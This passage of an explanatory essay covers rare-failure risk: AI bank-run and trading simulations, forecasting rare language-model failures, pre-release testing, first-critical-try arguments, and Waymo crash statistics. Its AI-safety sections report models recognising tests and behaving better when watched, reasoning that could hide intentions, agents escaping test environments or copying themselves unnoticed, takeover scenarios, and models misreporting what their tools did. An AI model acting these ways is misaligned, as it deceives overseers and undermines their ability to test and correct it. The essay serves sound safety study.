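2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ (theta) measures the strength of the fund's investments. Each departure costs the fund 1.25, because it has to sell assets at a loss to pay the departing investor. With θ at 0.6, the payoffs are:

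| Other investors who leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor should stay if fewer than 20 of the other 29 leave. Leaving is best whatever the others do when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, either a run or no run can be stable, and the fund's finances alone do not determine which happens.

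One group of AI investors used Q-learning, a method that learns from trial and error. Without a risk of default, they all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues then changed the rules so that investors who stayed received a payment with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This kept the average payoff the same, but the Q-learning investors now left at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying was best.

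The way the programs learned explains this. After each round, a program's estimate of an action's value became 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would lower that estimate to about 0.94, below the estimate for leaving. The chance of this in any given five rounds is only 0.03%, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate for leaving is higher, a program stays only when it experiments, which it does less and less often, so it seldom gets the payoffs that would correct its estimate for staying.

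These investors overreacted to a few bad rounds, whereas the bus app learned too little from four snowy rides. When Anand and colleagues made defaults less costly but kept the average payoff the same, the investors' bias became much smaller.

The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, a large language model that reasons in writing before it decides. They calculated the average payoffs correctly, and the risk of default hardly affected their decisions. This supports the objection that reasoning can replace experience. But in the middle range they disagreed about what the others would do, even though all 30 had received the same instructions. They coordinated much better after each received a slightly different private estimate of θ, because each could then reason that the others would leave if their estimates were below a certain level. However, the instructions gave them the exact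 payoffs and the number of investors who might leave, both of which a firm has to guess in a real crisis.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven language models over several rounds, with each decision affecting the situation in later rounds. In one game, 15 depositors, all run by the same model, decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it failed in 77% of 35 trials. It failed in all five trials for four of the models and survived all five for DeepSeek's model.

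DeepSeek's model did worse in another game, in which eight lenders decided whether to renew loans to a company, and the company defaulted in all five trials. Claude Sonnet did better in this game than in the bank game. The bank failed in every trial, but the company survived in three out of five. With only five trials per model in each game, the exact rates are uncertain, but a model that behaves safely in one kind of crisis may not do so in another, even when both involve the same basic choice.

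Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which failure was a serious possibility, so these failure rates are not forecasts for real banks. The agents also behaved differently when depositors could form a coalition and promise to keep their money in the bank, and failures fell from 77% to 26%.

### When firms use similar models

If many firms use similar AI models, they may all pull their money out or all stay invested. They could absorb a small shock by buying when prices fall, or turn it into a crash by selling together. The *Ex Machina* experiment with Q-learning investors showed both outcomes.

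UK financial firms increasingly depend on the same AI suppliers. Three companies supplied 44% of their outside AI models in 2024, up from 18% in 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

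Evidence from the US Federal Reserve seems more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat a trading experiment in which 32 finance professionals had received private clues about an asset's value and watched one another trade. The professionals followed their clues 46% to 51% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, while the models followed theirs 61% to 97% of the time. The professionals ignored their clues because of earlier trades in about 20% of decisions, compared with 0% to 9% for the models. When the models ignored their clues, they traded against the crowd.

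But the AI agents' reasoning was fragile. They still behaved sensibly when Hansen and Lee labelled good news green and bad news red, but made very few rational decisions with the colours swapped. The experiment also measured only whether agents copy one another. Agents with similar training can make the same mistake without observing each other, and Hansen and Lee left that danger to other research.

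In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. These unexplained parts were correlated between models, and the correlation was stronger between more capable models. By the variance formula used above for hedge funds, the average of the unexplained parts across an unlimited number of such models would still have about half the variance of a single model's.

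Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several suppliers may protect banks less than they expect. The link with capability needs further testing because the 21 pairs it is based on come from only seven models and so are not independent.

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. Agreement helped as long as the shared information was accurate.

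They also showed every AI trader eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every AI order pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42% to 68% did with the false comments, depending on the model. The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience to bad advice. It still shows how the same shared behaviour can steady or destabilise a market, and a good record with accurate information would not have revealed the danger.

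Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which would leave less time to correct such mistakes. He adds that an AI system has more reason to run if it predicts that the authorities won't help in time.

### Trust that peaks at the wrong time

In finance, wrong-way risk usually means that a firm's exposure to a trading partner grows just as that partner becomes less able to pay. Danielsson applies the term to AI. As an AI system performs well in normal times, people trust it more and give it more important decisions. They then depend on it most in a crisis, when it has little or no relevant experience.

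This can happen gradually. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) describes how AI's success at simple tasks encourages firms to use it for harder ones, especially when doing so saves money on experts. Good results also encourage more risk-taking. The longer an AI system is in charge, the harder it becomes to switch off, because people no longer understand how it represents the financial system.

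Suppose a system makes good decisions on ordinary days but fails on any day that threatens survival. If days that threaten survival come once in 1,000 and are independent, the system has a 37% chance of a perfect record after 1,000 trading days, or about four years. Its managers might then let it control ten times as much money. It would be as likely to fail the next day as it was on its first, but it could lose ten times as much.

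Averages can hide this kind of risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives an example in which several factors determine the loss from an AI agent's actions. Multiplying the factors' averages gives an expected loss of $838, but the correct figure is $1,775 because the factors tend to be high at the same time. The 99% value at risk is $16,764, and the 99.9% value at risk is $373,084. Attackers trigger 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%.

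Human supervisors could limit wrong-way risk by overruling a system, but they may not keep up if systems at many firms need help at once. They may also rely on the same few models as the firms they supervise. Danielsson warns that they would then miss the same risks as the firms, and might mistake agreement between the models for evidence that the financial system is safe.

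## AI behaviour that has never been observed

The developer of a new AI model often has no example of the behaviour that would do the most harm, whereas banks and regulators can study earlier crises, even though the next one will differ. If a chatbot never explains how to make a weapon during testing, it may be safe, or the testers may have asked too few questions to find a rare failure. The model may also be so new that most of the evidence comes from an older one. Or it may misbehave only in situations that have not arisen yet and that nobody can safely stage, such as having real control of a power grid.

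When developers have too few tests, they can extrapolate from the ones they have. They can also try a new model on real conversations before release. Neither method helps much with circumstances that nobody can create for a test.

### Finding risk in harmless answers

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that had not appeared in their tests. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. Unlike an ordinary test, which records only whether the behaviour appeared, this probability shows how likely a harmful answer was even when the sampled answer was harmless.

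If the behaviour is a specific sentence, researchers can calculate its probability directly, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word. This lets them measure probabilities far too small to detect by asking the model the same question repeatedly.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the more queries people send, the more extreme the worst of them is likely to be. To forecast the worst query, Jones and colleagues turned each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

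score = −log(−log p)

The score rises by about 0.69 whenever the number of zeros in the odds halves, for example from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries that score above s) ≈ b − a × s

This is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted it to the ten highest scores in a test and then extended it. In a set of n queries, the worst one should score near the level that only one query in n exceeds, which is

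score of the one-in-n query ≈ (log n + b)/a

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the scores in between lie on the line.

| Queries | Score of the one-in-n query | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.000001% | test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
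| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% | forecast |

If the line holds, asking 1,000 queries once each gives about a 0.6% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 100,000 queries, the chance is about 44%, even though the one-in-100,000 query produces the behaviour only one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological hazards, then used small sets of them to forecast results for much larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

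| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Forecasts of the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how many queries exceed a danger level | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Average error for the chance of any harmful answer | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

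The bell curve did worse because it mostly describes ordinary queries. The third row of the table is the most relevant to unobserved behaviour, because no test query in those trials had reached the danger level.

An average error of a factor of 50 is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Many of those errors were probably harmless, since mistaking a chance of one in 10²⁰ for one in 10²⁴ would not change any decision. The average error was below 0.02 when measured as the difference between probabilities.

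They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, depending on its instructions. The line's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But the gap was narrower, 0.14 against 0.18, in the trials where a developer most needs a forecast, those in which none of the tested instructions had made the bad option the more likely choice.

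None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover a millionfold increase and would still depend on ten scores.

### When the sample misses a dangerous group

Using the straight line means assuming that the tail's shape parameter ξ is zero, the same assumption that made the storm at Maiquetía look almost impossible.

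Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that these forecasts are usually too high, even when the line is exactly right. Ten scores always scatter a little around the line. The method estimates rank from score, then reads the line backwards to get a score for a given rank, and the scatter tends to make this backward reading too steep. In the example above, the one-in-100,000 query has a true elicitation probability of 10%, but a forecast with the average bias would put it at about 29%. The bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further.

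Overestimating a danger is usually the safer mistake, but it does not make the forecast an upper limit. Even if a developer knew exactly what level one query in n exceeds on average, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of n queries exceeded it.

A more serious error happens when a small group of queries is much more dangerous than the rest and the test contains none of them. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting the temperature deeper down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and readings above it do not reveal the drop.

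If a share ε (epsilon) of all queries belongs to the dangerous group, the chance that m test queries miss it and N queries in use include it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one query in 20,000 is dangerous, there is a 94% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will include no dangerous ones while 100,000 queries in use will include at least one. When this happens, the ten highest test scores all come from the safer group, and the line fits them as well as it would if there were no dangerous queries.

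Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. In one example, they forecast a 35% chance that the worst prompt would reveal the password, but the actual figure was 93%. They then trained the model to make its own failures easier to forecast. At first this often made the model more dangerous, because a model that fails often is also predictable, so they had to block every change that would have raised the risk of failure. With that restriction, the squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60, but by a factor of only about 1.4 for a model about 13 times as large.

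In both experiments the researchers designed the dangerous group themselves, so they knew what the test had missed. A developer who doesn't know of such a group cannot tell from the ten scores whether one exists.

### Replaying real conversations

Extrapolation also needs test queries that resemble the ones people will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI gets them. The researchers take conversations between users and an older model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other language models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

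The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a given kind of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven of the 13. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

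The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalised their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
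| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents the result as if it had searched for it. This happened 21 times as often as the simulation predicted, and assuming no change from the previous model would have been much more accurate. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better on average than assuming no change. But it was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer who has just altered a model mainly wants to know about.

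To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The user messages were now real, but the largest errors remained, so those errors came mostly from technical differences between the simulation and the live service. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think they have since fixed the main problem.

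The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have exposed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold, about one in 35,000, for finding entirely new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 conversations,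 and they assumed that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

Old conversations also show only what people asked of older models. If a new model can do something no earlier model could, users will ask for things those conversations do not contain.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they look real. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real case out of 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of tests. Testers will see one failure in 100,000 tests. Running more of the same tests would only measure that lower rate more precisely.

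Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test. It identified about 99% or more of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests. But it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so by this measure the simulated conversations were about as convincing as real ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the study also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. The model stated that it was being tested for good behaviour in 27% of tests designed to reveal scheming, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might check or score its work in 62% of those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. An automated monitor rated the effect of this second kind of reasoning on the model's decisions at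 an average of 50 out of 100 in the scheming tests and less than 0.1 in real conversations.

These ratings are reliable only if the written reasoning is a fair guide to what determines the answer. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

A convincing test is harder to build for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools. If researchers let an unreleased agent act on live systems, it could do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools, then asked another model to judge which work sessions were real and which were simulated. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 12% of pairs. Once the simulator had the original files, past tool results and read-only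 access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

That realism came from a detailed record of the real work. Nobody has a record of an AI system that could escape human control if it tried, so a simulation of that situation can't be based on one. An agent able to exploit a real opportunity to escape might also be able to recognise a fake one.

### Mistakes that retraining cannot undo

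Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), separates low-stakes from high-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain it. Nobody then has to foresee every unfamiliar situation, because although the system may do badly at first, it learns from the new data before the losses become serious.

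France's electricity forecasters were in roughly this position during the 2020 lockdown, because people could correct bad forecasts and update the models as new data arrived.

Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ (rho) be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, below a constant multiple of

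ρ × k × √T

If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k is 10, the limit on total loss is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 over a million. The limit on the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01, because early mistakes matter less as the number of decisions grows. But if one decision can do 100 million units of harm, the limit over a million decisions is a trillion, which is too high to offer any protection. Mathematicians have proved such limits only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano expects networks to behave similarly.

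He assumes low stakes in order to isolate one part of the alignment problem, which is giving a system the right goal to learn from. He does not claim that AI will stay in low-stakes settings. Even when the stakes of each step are low, a system could do great damage through thousands of small steps if people did not understand their combined effect.

In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do irreversible harm, as in the earlier examples of ruin. A decision by an AI system might also remove people's ability to retrain it. If an agent took control of its own training, or of enough money and computers to resist being switched off, its developers would have new data but could not use it to retrain the agent.

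*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the common claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith defines this as the first time an AI system could take over the world if it chose to. From then on, safety depends on what the system chooses rather than on what it is able to do. He adds that the argument needs a separate reason to think failure is likely, because being unable to learn from a failure is not enough to make it worrying. For example, someone who drank deadly poison from a water bottle could not learn from the mistake, but the chance that a bottle is poisoned is tiny.

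### Whether smaller failures come first

Many researchers reply that less harmful failures will warn of worse ones. Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Some warnings have already come. In 2026, more than one developer disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments.

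The chance of an early warning depends on when a system would act. Suppose a system would act on 1% of its minor opportunities to cause harm. After 500 such opportunities, there is a 99.3% chance that it has acted at least once. But if it acts only when it is almost certain to succeed, 500 minor opportunities may produce no warning. Waiting for such an opportunity requires good judgement, because a system that overrates its chances will act too early. Early warnings are therefore a realistic hope, but they are most likely to come from the systems with the poorest judgement.

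Developers also have to notice a warning and respond to it well. Suppose they catch an agent trying to copy itself to another computer, and train it not to. The agent may learn not to copy itself, or it may learn not to do so when someone is likely to notice. Either lesson could produce the same behaviour in every later test. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with trial and error: reusing the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may end up with one whose faults the tests miss.

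So far, people have only observed AI systems while they could still correct them, much as the asthma records came mostly from patients who had received intensive care. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* quotes a list of dangers in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the move from safe to dangerous conditions as a large distribution shift.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Few participants in the discussion below the essay deny that earlier failures are informative. As one of them observes, they disagree about how much of what people learn will carry over to more powerful systems, and the essay does not settle that.

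Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a difficult technical feat that worked the first time. He says engineers generally manage this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. A rocket on a test stand obeys the same physics as a rocket in flight, and it does not behave differently when engineers are watching, as an AI might. The reply about early warnings therefore refutes the claim that people can learn nothing before the critical moment, but it does not show that they will learn enough.

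People can also ignore a clear warning. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and relied on rules in the operating manual, but the control system did not display a key number that operators needed in order to follow them.

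Developers can avoid some critical tries. Carlsmith argues that people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over, for example by keeping power widely distributed and strengthening defences. This would reduce the danger without anyone having to predict what a system would do with such power. It is harder to protect against many systems acting together, particularly if people need some AI systems to keep others in check.

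Like the hedge funds that all sold at once in August 2007, AI systems could also cause a disaster without coordinating. Carlsmith points out that timing then matters a great deal. People may have dealt with one agent that escaped human control by the time a second escapes six months later, but they may have to deal with both at once if the escapes are only days apart.

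## What few or no failures can prove

When a system has passed every test, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. It often takes an enormous number of trials to rule out the failure rates that matter most.

### The rule of three

To find the highest plausible failure rate p, we set the chance that n independent trials all pass to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

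p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A thousand failure-free trials put the rate below 0.3%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases takes 300,000 failure-free trials.

Once failures do occur, the tester can measure the rate. As with any rare event, the typical error depends on the number of recorded cases, which is about np in n trials, so

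relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

If the system fails once in a million cases, measuring its failure rate with a typical relative error of 10% takes 100 million trials. If the system were ten times safer, the same precision would take ten times as many trials.

### Miles needed to prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied both calculations to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Google's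 test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

The 275 million figure applies only if the fleet has no deaths, and even a very safe fleet might have some. We can extend the calculation to tests that allow a few deaths. The last column is for a fleet whose true death rate is a fifth of the human rate.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance that the safer fleet passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
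| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |
| 3 | 711 million | 93% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test begins, because moving down a row after each death gives a dangerous fleet several chances to pass.

### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Google's project became Waymo. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same places, whoever was at fault. The counts below were calculated from its published differences and percentages. The ranges allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own counts.

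| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

With the five areas combined, these results are conclusive for all three outcomes. Three serious crashes are far too few to measure Waymo's rate precisely, but clearly fewer than 58. Showing that a system is far better than a benchmark takes much less data than measuring exactly how good it is.

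There is less evidence for individual cities. Waymo had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so by the rule of three its rate there is below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. It also had none in Atlanta, but in only 8.6 million miles. The upper limit there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the record doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers in Atlanta.

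An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also found fewer crashes. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). With 64 crashes, the typical error is about 12%, so chance could not explain a gap of that size. However, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, on a small sample. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

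Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of their standard. Waymo does not have such a record if it includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after another car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

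### When the count has to start again

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and that failure is as likely in testing as in use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, uses the same calculation to set a test distance. It adds that the result applies to real driving only if the test covers enough of the hazardous situations the car will meet, including ones nobody has identified yet.

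A software update can suddenly change the chance of failure. Waymo's cars had long been programmed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, this happened only with the new release. The cars had previously driven millions of miles with the same feature without this failure.

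Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the installation (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

If we treat each release as a new system, we have almost no evidence about deaths. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks. Each release then covers 40 million miles, and even a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 65% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo combines all its releases for this reason, and points out that researchers do the same when they study emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating the effect of the whole programme so far, but Waymo relies on separate tests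 before deployment to assess the safety of the next release.

A new place can also change the rate. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so the overall figure depends on the mix of cities. None of those cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

A good record on city streets could not have revealed the problem that Waymo's cars had on freeways. In April 2026, six of the cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

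Those seven entries also show why independence matters. Human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, but every car in a fleet may run the same software and meet the same confusing cones on the same day. If 98 failures occur in groups of seven, they contain about as much information as 14 independent failures, and the typical error in the measured rate is 27% instead of the 10% expected from 98 independent failures.

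### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft makers face a stricter target than car makers, commonly less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for the most critical flight systems. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one computer and 34 years for 10,000 computers running day and night.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method then available could avoid the problem. One proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by majority vote. If two versions each fail independently in one run out of 10,000, they will fail together once in 100 million runs. But if just 1% of the first version's failures coincide with failures of the second, they will fail together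 once in a million runs, 100 times as often. Ruling out that higher rate by testing requires millions of runs of the two versions together, and showing that the rate is below one in 100 million requires 300 million.

Knight and Leveson (1986) had already run 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, much as the AI weather models tended to miss the same records.

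Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the observer starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure,

chance of another t hours without one = T/(T + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of running for another 100 without failing and a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another billion is about one in a million. If someone is confident after a test of ordinary length that a program will run for a billion hours, most of that confidence must come from something other than the test.

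Prior evidence can come from a mathematical proof, a design simple enough for experts to check fully, or experience with similar systems. It helps most when it rules out the faults that testing would miss. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and then run it for 50,000 hours without a failure. If a dangerous fault would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average, their doubt falls from 10% to 0.07%. If it would cause one every million hours, their doubt falls only to 9.6%.

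Some researchers have reanalysed Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way, since nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. One of them explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on what people could justify beforehand. Waymo has some prior evidence on deaths from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that happen now, but the set could not include a kind that only a driverless car would cause.

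Testers can also learn more from each trial by focusing tests on likely failures and then correcting the result for that choice. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes this approach.

### Near misses as extra evidence

A clean record may still contain events that almost became disasters. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations learn when they have very few cases. Organisations can examine a single event in much more detail and from several points of view, or treat events that nearly happened as part of the record. For example, pilots at an airline that has never had a mid-air collision can still report when two aircraft came too close.

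Elicitation probabilities provide the same kind of evidence about language models.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where fast roads might flood. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo didn't need to estimate a failure rate first, because this single event had shown how the failure happened.

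Waymo reacted more slowly when its cars entered closed freeways. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (Koopman) argues that the first entry into a construction zone, on 11 April, should have led to an immediate investigation and a halt if necessary. Five more cars did the same eight days later. Waymo changed its software in June, but eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that another three did so within days of a further update. California then banned the cars from its freeways.

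None of those eleven autumn entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is weak reassurance because, with eleven trials, the exact form of the rule of three still allows a collision in up to 24% of such entries, and the limit would be higher if some of the entries were related. March and colleagues point out that people can read a near miss as evidence of how close the danger came or as evidence that the defences worked.

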